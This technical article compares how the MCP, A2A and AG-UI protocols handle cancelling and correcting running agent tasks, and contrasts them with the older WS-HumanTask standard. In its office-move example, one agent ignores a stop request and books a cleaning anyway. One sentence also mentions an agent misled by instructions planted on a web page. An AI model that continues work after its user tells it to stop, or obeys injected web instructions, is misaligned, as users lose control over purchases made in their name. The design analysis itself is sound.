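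Under MCP 2026-07-28, how a client stops a tool call depends on how it connects to the server. Over the internet, the client closes the connection for that call, and Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires the server to treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A server on the user's own computer has no separate connection for each call, so the client sends a `notifications/cancelled` message with the request's identifier and, optionally, a reason. The server SHOULD then stop work and send no reply, but it MAY ignore the message if it has already finished or can't stop.

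A closed connection doesn't indicate why it closed, so the rail operator's server can't distinguish a traveller who tapped "Stop" from one whose phone lost its signal, and it must treat both as cancellations. If the server sold the ticket just before the traveller tapped "Stop", it can't send the confirmation over that connection.

Disconnecting doesn't stop a call that the server has turned into a task. The client has to send `tasks/cancel`, and the exchange might go like this, with some fields left out:

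```text
{"id": 20, "method": "tasks/cancel", "params": {"taskId": "c41f...e07"}}
{"id": 20, "result": {"resultType": "complete"}}
{"id": 21, "method": "tasks/get", "params": {"taskId": "c41f...e07"}}
{"id": 21, "result": {"resultType": "complete", "status": "completed"}}
```

In the second line, the server only acknowledges the request. The fourth shows that it finished the job anyway and bought the ticket. The Tasks extension allows this because Chang and McCaffrey define cancellation as "cooperative", so "the server decides whether and when to honor it". In MCP 2025-11-25, the server replied with the task's current state. Chang and McCaffrey reduced the reply to an acknowledgement because a separate program often does the work and decides later whether to stop.

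After sending a cancellation request, a client can keep polling to learn the outcome, but it MAY instead delete all its records of the task immediately. Since MCP has no standard way to list tasks, an app could display "Cancelled", discard the identifier and leave a purchase going through that the traveller can't find. Work that continues after everyone who requested it has stopped tracking it is called orphaned work.

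To stop a task in A2A 1.0, the client calls `CancelTask`. The agent tries to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but "success is not guaranteed", according to the A2A Protocol. If the task has already finished, the agent returns `TaskNotCancelableError`, but Redpanda's command shows the finished task's state unchanged, according to *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*. An A2A task also doesn't depend on any one connection, so a developer used to MCP who only closed the connection would leave the task running.

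AG-UI's client library has an `abortRun()` function that cancels the current run. But AG-UI specifies that a run ends with either `RUN_FINISHED` or `RUN_ERROR`, and neither has a standard outcome for a run that the user stopped. Frameworks have added their own ways to handle cancellation. For example, trpc-agent-go, a framework for Go, has a separate route for cancellation requests.

### One stop button, three agents

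Suppose the landlord calls off the office move. Purchasing agent B has already given jobs to three other companies' agents: C is rebooking the delivery, a cleaning firm's agent is arranging a clean, and an electrician's is arranging a visit. At 10:30 the office manager taps "Stop everything". Assistant A sends `CancelTask` to B, and B sends it to the other three.

| Agent | Reply to B | What has happened | What the office manager should see |
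|---|---|---|---|
| C | `TaskNotCancelableError` | C booked a van at 10:28 | "Too late to stop. You have a van booking for Thursday." |
| Cleaning firm's agent | The task, still in `WORKING` | The agent ignores the request and books a clean at 10:41 | "Stop requested, still working", and later "You have a cleaning booking" |
| Electrician's agent | None | B can't tell | "No reply. You may have a booking." |

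B can safely resend the third request, because under A2A 1.0 repeated cancellations have the same effect as one. But B shouldn't report that job as stopped until the electrician's agent replies.

B also has to fit three different results into the single state of its own task, and A2A has no state for "stopping" or "partly stopped". If B moves straight to `CANCELED`, its task ends and the stream of updates to A closes. B then can't use that task to report the booking that the cleaning firm's agent makes at 10:41, and the office manager may not find out until the cleaners arrive. B should instead stay in `WORKING`, with a message listing the unfinished cancellations, until it has heard from every agent or given up.

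B might not pass the request on. The description of `CancelTask` covers one task and doesn't mention work the agent has given to other agents. Within a single program, the framework can pass the request on automatically. ADK, Google's Agent Development Kit, passes a stop signal to subagents, Google's Gemini models and MCP tool calls. But the signal may not reach agents that run elsewhere. The A2A cancellation in Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* doesn't support remote agents.

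*A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows*, a guide for developers, calls orphaned work a common source of surprise bills in chains of agents. It recommends recording which agent delegated each task, using that record to pass cancellations down the chain, and logging who cancelled and why.

Even a correctly connected stop button can mislead the user about whether the agent has stopped. Agno's *Cancel Agent Run* warns that an acknowledged cancel request doesn't establish that it has. The function in TanStack's *requestRunCancel* records the user's request but doesn't change the run's status, because only the program driving the agent can detect when it has stopped. An app built this way can show "Stopping" first and "Stopped" later.

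By contrast, the small AG-UI client in koel's *Cancel a run* discards every event after a cancellation, even if the agent's server keeps sending them. Cancelling feels immediate and can't freeze the app, but the user can't see whether the agent is still working.

A2A could borrow a rule from the defence company Anduril's system for assigning tasks to agents. Under its *CancelTask*, an agent that can't cancel must report a rejection and explain why. The office manager would then know within seconds that the cleaning firm's agent was going ahead, and might have time to phone the firm.

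### Stopping is different from undoing

Cancelling C's task wouldn't have cancelled the van booking, even if C had agreed to stop. Once C has made the booking, somebody has to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as cancelling a booking, refunding a payment or sending a correction to an earlier email.

D's `cancel_order` tool released the van but not the money, so the €480 question was about a compensating action. An app shouldn't present compensating actions as a simple "Undo", because they can cost money, need the user's consent or fail.

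To get rid of the new van, B would have to:

1. Read C's finished task to find out exactly what it booked.
2. Give C a new task to cancel the booking, because a finished task accepts no more messages.
3. Pass any cancellation fee up to the office manager for approval.
4. Check that the carrier has actually released the van.

The order of cancellation matters when one action depends on another. If B had also bought a parking permit for the van, it should cancel the van first. If it cancelled the permit first and then couldn't cancel the van, the driver would arrive with nowhere to park.

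The electrician's silence is harder to deal with because B doesn't know whether there is anything to reverse. Asking the electrician to cancel any booking under a particular order number is harmless if no booking exists, but refunding a payment that never happened would create a new problem.

The protocols offer little help with compensation, which means reversing a completed action by taking another. None of MCP's four tool annotations identifies which tool reverses another, so the AI model has to work this out from the tools' descriptions. Developers can reduce the need for compensation by having agents place a temporary hold before they buy, and by leaving purchases and emails until the end of a job.

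A stopped job may also have produced something useful, such as a shortlist of carriers. `CancelTask` returns the A2A task, which can include its output so far. Under MCP 2026-07-28, a server SHOULD send nothing after a client cancels a tool call, and a cancelled task has no `result` field. The A2A guide advises developers to decide in advance whether to show partial output clearly labelled "incomplete", resume from it or discard it. It suggests discarding medical, legal and financial output that could mislead someone.

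### Changing the work without stopping it

Suppose the wedding moves to Sunday while the rail operator's `wait_for_seat` task is still watching for Saturday tickets. The traveller's app might try to send the news like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 22, "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "c41f...e07",
    "inputResponses": {
      "new_day": { "action": "accept", "content": { "day": "Sunday" } }
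    }
  }
}
```

The Tasks extension doesn't allow the client to send `new_day` here, because a client may only answer requests for input that are still open, and this server never requested that value. The server can ignore the entry and still return its usual empty acknowledgement, so the app might display "Sent" while the server keeps searching for Saturday seats.

Under a July 2026 draft of Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a client can't redirect an ordinary tool call in progress either. It can only close the connection, because the draft defines no notifications from the client to the server.

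The server's developer could add a tool, `change_search`, that takes an identifier for the search. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog for version 2026-07-28 recommends such identifiers for information that must last from one call to the next. The assistant's AI model could read the tool's description and call the tool without any change to the protocol. But Chang and McCaffrey also let client software hide the whole task from the rest of the app until the result arrives, and a model waiting for `wait_for_seat` to return may be unable to call anything else.

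In AG-UI, an open interrupt blocks ordinary input on the thread. An agent can declare a capability called `interventions`, meaning people can modify its plan while it works, but the definition doesn't include a message for doing so. Some clients delay messages sent during a run. assistant-ui's *Runtime options*, for example, lists an experimental setting that stores them and delivers them when the run has settled. A traveller who writes "Make it Sunday" during a run could therefore be too late to stop the agent from buying a ticket for Saturday.

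A2A 1.0 is more flexible. A client can send a message with a task's identifier to "continue or refine" the task, and agents MAY accept messages while a task is in `WORKING`. The office manager's assistant could send B this, and B could send a similar message to C:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m8",
    "taskId": "buy-4",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "The van also needs a tail lift." }]
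  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

Even if B replies immediately, A receives only the task, which has no standard field showing whether B has accepted the change. A2A tells clients to check the agent card for certain optional features, but accepting corrections isn't one of them, so A has to send a correction to find out whether B will accept it.

### Starting again

If an agent doesn't accept corrections during a task, the user can cancel the task and start a new one. Suppose D's search for a van takes 12 minutes, and after 10 minutes the office manager remembers the tail lift. An agent that accepted the correction might only need to check which of the vans it had already found were suitable. Starting a new search brings the total to 22 minutes, and any van D was holding may go to another customer.

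Restarting too quickly is also risky, because the first agent may ignore the cancellation and the office manager could end up with two vans. The safest approach is to wait until the old task has ended, check what it did, and compensate for that if necessary before restarting. This may take longer than letting the first search finish.

In A2A, a new task can refer to an earlier one through `referenceTaskIds`, and the agent SHOULD use the earlier task to understand the new request, which makes a second attempt a little easier. Neither MCP 2026-07-28 nor A2A 1.0 has a message for pausing work while the user thinks, though a 2026 IETF draft proposes pauses that the agent must confirm.

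### How often do people interrupt?

The available figures come from programmers, who usually watch one agent on their own screen. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one prompt. They pushed back after the agent had finished in 45.7% of turns, for example by correcting its work or reporting that something had failed.

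These users lose little by waiting, because the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds and 90% took less than a minute and a half. Many turns probably ended before anyone could have interrupted them. The longest 0.1% lasted at least 55 minutes, which is closer to the jobs the office manager delegates. The developers in the study were also early adopters, and AI models labelled the pushback.

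Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than new ones. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had received enough help (7%), they wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or their requirements had changed (5%).

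Over a third of the interruptions therefore came from people who had something to tell the agent and may not have wanted it to stop. This is the best evidence for letting users correct agents while they work. The 5% figure suggests that changes of plan like the traveller's are a small part of the demand, at least in programming, and that most corrections concern facts the agent didn't have.

Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how they divided the coding with the agent. If agents asked at the right moments, users would need to interrupt less often. On Anthropic's internal projects, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while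 Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

Agents also have to be able to use a correction when it arrives. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models often became substantially less accurate when given new information partway through their reasoning. Extra guidance in the prompt removed the loss on two sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder mathematics and programming problems. The researchers couldn't test closed models because their interfaces didn't allow interruptions during reasoning, and today's models may do better. A protocol could avoid much of this difficulty by delivering corrections between an agent's steps.

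*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests a situation closer to the traveller's. Its benchmark interrupts agents as they use websites, by default about 60% of the way through a task, and keeps their progress. The user then adds, revises or withdraws a requirement.

### What would a "steer" message need?

A standard message for corrections would let any app offer a text box beside its stop button. This one is invented:

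```json
{
  "method": "tasks/steer",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "c41f...e07",
    "steerId": "s-1",
    "lastSeen": "2026-12-03T19:40:00Z",
    "change": "revise",
    "text": "Sunday instead of Saturday. Same budget."
  }
}
```

The server would have to report whether it had applied the change, refused it or received it too late. Servers could declare in advance whether they accept such messages, so that apps don't show a text box that does nothing.

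The `lastSeen` field handles messages that cross in transit. Suppose C asks whether to pay €90 extra for a van on Thursday, just as the office manager types "Yes, and it needs a tail lift" in reply to an earlier update. In A2A 1.0, answers and corrections are both ordinary messages on the task, so C could mistake the "yes" for consent to the €90. With `lastSeen`, the message would show that the office manager had not yet seen the question, and C could ask again.

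In a chain, one correction can also succeed for some jobs and fail for others. B may be able to change the cleaning but not the van, so it would need to report the result for each job. If B reported only "applied", the user would not see that C had already booked the van for the wrong day.

Conflicting instructions are harder to resolve with a protocol field. Two people travelling together can follow the same A2A task, and one might ask for Sunday while the other asks for a later train on Saturday. The agent could simply follow the latest message, but its sender may not have seen the earlier one. For anything expensive, the agent should probably stop and ask.

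A correction can also conflict with an earlier approval. If the traveller approves a non-refundable £54 ticket for Saturday and then changes the day to Sunday, the agent needs a new approval before it pays, because the first covered only the Saturday ticket.

The protocol would also have to specify who may send corrections. Chang and McCaffrey point out that an MCP task's identifier may be its only protection. A stranger who obtained it could already cancel the office manager's delivery, and a steer message would also let them send the furniture to a different address.

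Agents in the middle of a chain present a similar problem. B must be able to redirect C, because A doesn't have C's task identifier. But C can't tell whether B is passing on a correction from the office manager, serving its own commercial interests, or following instructions from a web page that tricked its AI model. A cautious server could let anyone entitled to cancel a task also reduce its budget or remove an item, but require the user's confirmation before raising the budget or changing the address.

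## What did earlier standards for human tasks provide?

In the 2000s, makers of business software had no standard way to record who should answer a question, or which colleague should get it if that person was away. In 2010 they published a standard that covered both. MCP 2026-07-28, A2A 1.0 and AG-UI 1.0 have no standard field for either.

### A workflow that needs a person

In the 2000s, many companies turned their internal systems into web services, which are programs that other programs can call over a network. BPEL (Business Process Execution Language) is a language for calling such services in a set order and handling errors. A bank could use it to collect the data for a mortgage automatically. But somebody had to approve loans above a certain amount, and BPEL had no step for a person to perform. BPEL's standards committee acknowledged in its FAQ, quoted by Cover Pages, that "BPEL was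 not designed for human workflow."

IBM and SAP wrote a white paper on how to fill this gap, and Active Endpoints, Adobe, BEA and Oracle later joined them, according to SAP (2007). The standards consortium OASIS formed a committee for the work in February 2008, with Red Hat, Sun and others also taking part (OASIS (2008)). In August 2010 the committee published two specifications:

- BPEL4People, in OASIS's *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* (2010), adds a "people activity" to BPEL, a step that waits for a person to do something.
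- WS-HumanTask 1.1, in OASIS's *Web Services – Human Task* (2010), defines the task that the person receives.

SAP compared BPEL4People to a socket in the process and WS-HumanTask to the plug that fits it. WS-HumanTask also works without BPEL, because any application can use it to create a human task.

WS-HumanTask involves three programs. The task parent creates the task, the task processor stores and tracks it, and the task client shows it to people in a to-do list. One client can combine tasks from several vendors' processors in a single list.

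In WS-HumanTask, a "task" is a piece of work for a person to do, whereas in A2A it is a job given to an agent.

### Who may do what

Suppose Lena files a €1,850 expense claim for a conference. Her company's software checks the receipts and then needs a manager's approval. WS-HumanTask has seven roles for the people involved:

| Role | In the example | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Task initiator | Lena | See the claim and its outcome |
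| Potential owners | Amir and Beth, both managers | Claim the task |
| Actual owner | Whichever manager claims it | Approve or reject, or pass the task on |
| Excluded owners | Lena | Nothing |
| Task stakeholders | Carla, the finance director | Watch, reassign, suspend or skip the task, and change its deadlines |
| Business administrators | Tom, who runs the expenses system | The same for every task of this type |
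| Notification recipients | Anyone who gets a reminder | Read the reminder and remove it |

Lena is both the initiator and an excluded person, and the exclusion takes precedence. She can't use any of the initiator's rights, and she couldn't approve her own claim even if she were also a manager. Banks call this kind of rule the "four-eyes principle" because a second person has to look at the decision.

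The task processor MUST make sure every task has at least one stakeholder and one business administrator. If the processor finds no potential owners, it still creates the task, and an administrator has to nominate someone. A question is therefore not lost if the person who should have answered it has left the company.

A task normally moves from `Created` to `Ready`, when several people can claim it, then to `Reserved`, when one person has it, and to `InProgress`. It ends as `Completed` or `Failed`. A task with only one potential owner skips `Ready`, since there is nobody else to claim it. The main operations change the state or the owner:

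| Operation | Effect | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A potential owner takes the task | `Reserved` |
| Release | The owner puts it back for the others | `Ready` |
| Delegate | One named person becomes the owner | `Reserved` |
| Forward | Other people replace the sender as potential owners | `Ready` |
| Suspend | The task pauses, optionally until a set time | `Suspended` |
| Skip | Nobody does the task, if its definition allows this | `Obsolete` |

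If someone releases a task halfway through, the next person gets their comments, attachments and partial results. A client can also query the processor for the operations the current user may perform, so it can hide a "Delegate" button that would fail.

### One expense claim, with an escalation

WS-HumanTask defines a start deadline, by which someone must begin the task, and a completion deadline, by which someone must finish it. Both are timed from when the processor creates the task. Missing either deadline can trigger an escalation, which notifies someone or reassigns the task.

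The company wants claims of €1,000 or more to move to the finance director if nobody has started on them within three days. This is the relevant part of the task definition:

```xml
<htd:startDeadline name="notStarted">
  <htd:for>P3D</htd:for>
  <htd:escalation name="largeClaim">
    <htd:condition>
      htd:getInput("ExpenseClaim")/amount >= 1000
    </htd:condition>
    <htd:reassignment>
      <htd:potentialOwners>
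        <htd:from logicalPeopleGroup="financeDirector"/>
      </htd:potentialOwners>
    </htd:reassignment>
  </htd:escalation>
</htd:startDeadline>
```

`P3D` means three days. The task processor looks up `financeDirector` in the company's staff directory and finds Carla. A second escalation with the opposite condition could remind Amir and Beth about smaller claims and leave the task with them.

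Beth claims the task on Monday and then falls ill. The task processor keeps a history of events, which looks like this by the end of the week:

| Time | Event | Owner afterwards | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Processor creates the task | None | `Ready` |
| Monday 11:00 | Beth claims it | Beth | `Reserved` |
| Thursday 09:00 | Deadline passes, processor reassigns the task | None | `Ready` |
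| Thursday 10:30 | Carla claims it | Carla | `Reserved` |
| Thursday 10:35 | Carla starts | Carla | `InProgress` |
| Thursday 10:50 | Carla approves the claim | Carla | `Completed` |

The deadline timer kept running after Beth claimed the task on Monday, because meeting the deadline requires somebody to start the work. If claiming a task stopped the timer, anyone could hold up that task indefinitely.

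The reply to the company's software can include the outcome, "Approve", and the name of the actual owner, Carla. The name isn't proof that Carla read the claim or was even at the keyboard, since a script using her login would leave the same record.

A deadline only triggers escalations and leaves the task open. Ending the task automatically requires an expiration time, which BPEL4People defines separately. When that time passes, the task moves to `Exited` and the process receives a `taskExpired` error. By default, tasks never expire.

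### What the approver sees

A task definition can include a name, a subject line and a longer description, each in several languages. The subject can be a template such as "Approve €{$amount} for {$name}", which the processor fills in from the task's input. This partly meets the "what you see is what you sign" requirement, because the amount on the screen comes from the same data as the claim. A2UI 1.0 also allows this but leaves the choice to the agent.

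The definition can also list the possible outcomes, here "Approve" and "Reject", which the client can show as buttons or a menu. For simple cases, WS-HumanTask has "lean tasks" with a flat list of fields: text, whole numbers, decimals, dates, yes-or-no values and choices. MCP's designers chose nearly the same field types for elicitation forms fifteen years later.

For anything richer, a task can have several "renderings", perhaps one for a desktop and one for a phone. But WS-HumanTask doesn't define what a rendering contains, so a form written for one vendor's client might not work in another's.

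### How the process cancels the task

Suppose Lena withdraws her claim on Wednesday. The company's software ends the process and sends the task an `exit` message, and the task processor MUST stop working on the task. Any subtasks Beth had created would end too. BPEL4People requires the process to ignore any answer that arrives afterwards.

This is much firmer than cancellation in A2A 1.0 or MCP's Tasks extension, where the other side may keep working. It is also easier to guarantee, because the `exit` message closes an entry in a to-do list, whereas `CancelTask` has to stop a program that another company runs and that may already have bought something.

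### Compared with the newer protocols

| | WS-HumanTask 1.1 | MCP 2026-07-28 | A2A 1.0 | AG-UI 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should answer | Named people or groups | Whoever is using the client | The client, which may be an agent | Whoever is using the app |
| Passing the question to a colleague | Delegate or forward | No message | No message | No message |
| Deadline | One or more for starting and for finishing | Hidden from the client, or one limit for the whole job in the Tasks extension | No field | One for each question |
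| If nobody answers | Reminder or reassignment | The server can give up | The agent decides | The question expires |
| Name of the person who answered | Actual owner | No field | No field | No standard field |
| How a refusal arrives | A listed outcome | `decline` | Free text | Inside the answer, under a name the agent chooses |

The office manager was in a meeting when carrier D's question about the €480 expired. An escalation rule that passed unanswered questions to a colleague after five minutes would have given someone else at the firm a chance to answer in time.

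The newer protocols are better in other ways. In BPEL, a designer decides in advance which steps need a person. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them beforehand, but an MCP host can hold back any tool call and ask the user. AG-UI lets a user edit a proposed action before approving it, and streams the agent's work to the screen. BPEL4People has "process stakeholders", who may observe a process, but both older specifications leave how to monitor one out of scope.

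The newer protocols are also far easier to implement. WS-HumanTask 1.1 is more than 200 pages long and builds on six other specifications. An MCP server can send a yes-or-no question with about twenty lines of JSON and doesn't have to store anything while waiting for the answer.

### Why did the older standards see so little use?

WS-HumanTask 1.1 became a Committee Specification in 2010, but OASIS's listing leaves the next level, "OASIS Standard", blank. OASIS's approval form for BPEL4People, from the same year, records no comments from the public review. OASIS's *15-day Public Review for WS-HumanTask v1.1* (2012) shows that the committee was still fixing defects that year, and OASIS closed the committee in November 2016. OASIS labels the committee's work "completed", and these records don't measure how many companies used the two standards, but they don't suggest much demand.

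Part of the trouble was BPEL, which Rosenthal (2009) wrote that people had considered the most promising standard for business processes a few years earlier, until its implementations disappointed them. *Still think you need BPEL* (2017) explains that a simple process would run on any vendor's product, but a useful one seemed to require the vendor's own extensions, which tied it to that product. Oracle, an early backer, appeared to be shifting towards BPMN, a notation for drawing processes as diagrams. In eWeek's *BPEL Gets Human*, the analyst Ron Schmelzer said that BPEL handled variability, exceptions and people badly, and that workflow alternatives had put pressure on its adoption.

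According to Method and Style's *BPEL4People Revisited*, roles, deadlines, escalation and task lists had been familiar to banks, insurers and utilities since the late 1980s. The article adds that some vendors counted themselves as adopters of BPEL4People merely because they had such features. Best Practice Software Engineering's *It becomes quietly around BPEL* (2009) similarly reports that vendors added BPEL itself as an extra module to products that worked well without it.

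These are mostly opinions from people in the industry, and they concern BPEL more than WS-HumanTask, but they are consistent with each other. A company that bought its process engine and task list from the same vendor had little reason to want a standard for connecting them.

That reason is weaker now. The office manager's question passes through four companies, and no single vendor can supply the whole chain. MCP and A2A are also already widely used, so an extension for assigning questions to people wouldn't depend on a new process language succeeding.

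The problem with vendor extensions could easily return, because A2A and AG-UI both let developers put whatever they like in metadata. If one company writes `answerBy` and another writes `deadline`, their agents won't be able to interpret each other's metadata, much as BPEL processes written for one vendor's engine stopped running on another's.

Much of WS-HumanTask also doesn't need to be in a protocol between companies. Carrier D doesn't need to know who covers for the office manager, and the firm probably wouldn't want to tell it. Assistant A could keep the list of colleagues and reassign the question to one of them, as long as it received D's deadline and could report who answered. WS-HumanTask itself left the staff directory to each company. A traveller booking a train alone has no colleagues to escalate to, and would benefit mainly from the deadline.

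### A 2026 draft that borrows from WS-HumanTask

Okutomi's draft, `draft-okutomi-agent-human-interaction-00`, tries to combine assignment, ownership and delegation from the older WS-HumanTask 1.1 with tasks and messages from A2A 1.0 and tool calls and requests for input from MCP 2026-07-28. It is an individual submission to the IETF, dated 18 August 2026, and describes itself as an "intentionally incomplete design note". It doesn't define any messages that programs could exchange.

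The draft's main idea is to separate responsibility for a task from carrying it out. An "assignment" links a task to the person or agent responsible for it, who can accept or decline. An "action" is a program's attempt to do something, and it has its own states. The draft also distinguishes the responsible party from whoever sends a request. If the office manager decides to cancel the delivery and assistant A sends the request, the manager is the "participant" and A is the "actor", and the record names both.

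Several rules follow from this separation:

- A slow reply from a person doesn't count as a failure of the assignment or the action.
- A successful action doesn't complete the assignment. The carrier may have cancelled the old delivery, but the manager still has to get the furniture moved.
- Taking responsibility away from someone doesn't stop an action that is already running. Whoever takes over has to cancel it separately.

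The third rule prevents a staff change from interrupting a payment halfway through. But a firm that removes an employee from a job might wrongly assume it has also stopped that employee's agents.

Okutomi's draft handles delegation differently from the older standard, WS-HumanTask. When Beth delegates a WS-HumanTask task to Amir, he becomes its owner. Under the draft, Amir would get his own assignment and Beth would keep hers, so she would still be answerable if he forgot about the task.

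Okutomi's draft also has a state, `INDETERMINATE`, for unknown outcomes. When the electrician's agent didn't reply to a cancellation, the office manager couldn't tell whether there was a booking. If trying again could have a second effect, the draft requires the software to find out what happened first.

Conversations with people go into an append-only history, where software can add entries but can't change or delete them. Suppose the office manager answers "Yes, cancel it" and five minutes later writes "No, ask whether they can move it instead." The second message is a `CORRECTION` that points to the first, and both are kept. The correction wouldn't restore a delivery that D had already cancelled, but in a dispute the firm could show when the manager changed their mind. A2A 1.0, by contrast, lets each agent decide which messages to keep.

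If the office manager taps "Pause", the action becomes `PAUSED` only when something confirms that the work has stopped. A's request alone doesn't change the state, and neither does C's failure to reply, so an accurate app would show "Pausing" until the confirmation arrives. Resuming requires new authorization and a new "lease generation", a marker of who currently has permission to run the action. The system that carries out the action rejects commands with an older marker, so a copy of the agent that missed the pause can't continue.

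Okutomi also keeps people out of the directories that agents search. An agent that needs a human expert has to use a separate opt-in service. It receives an anonymous identifier and a way to request contact, but no phone number or email address. People can withdraw their consent.

Public code already covers assignments and the history of questions and answers. In August 2026, the action states, including the confirmed pause, existed only in development code, which had no connection to an outside program that could carry out an action. So no one has tested whether another company's agent would reliably confirm a pause.

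The draft rightly doesn't treat a person's silence as a failure, but it has no escalation rule of its own to specify who should get the question next. WS-HumanTask already covered this in 2010.
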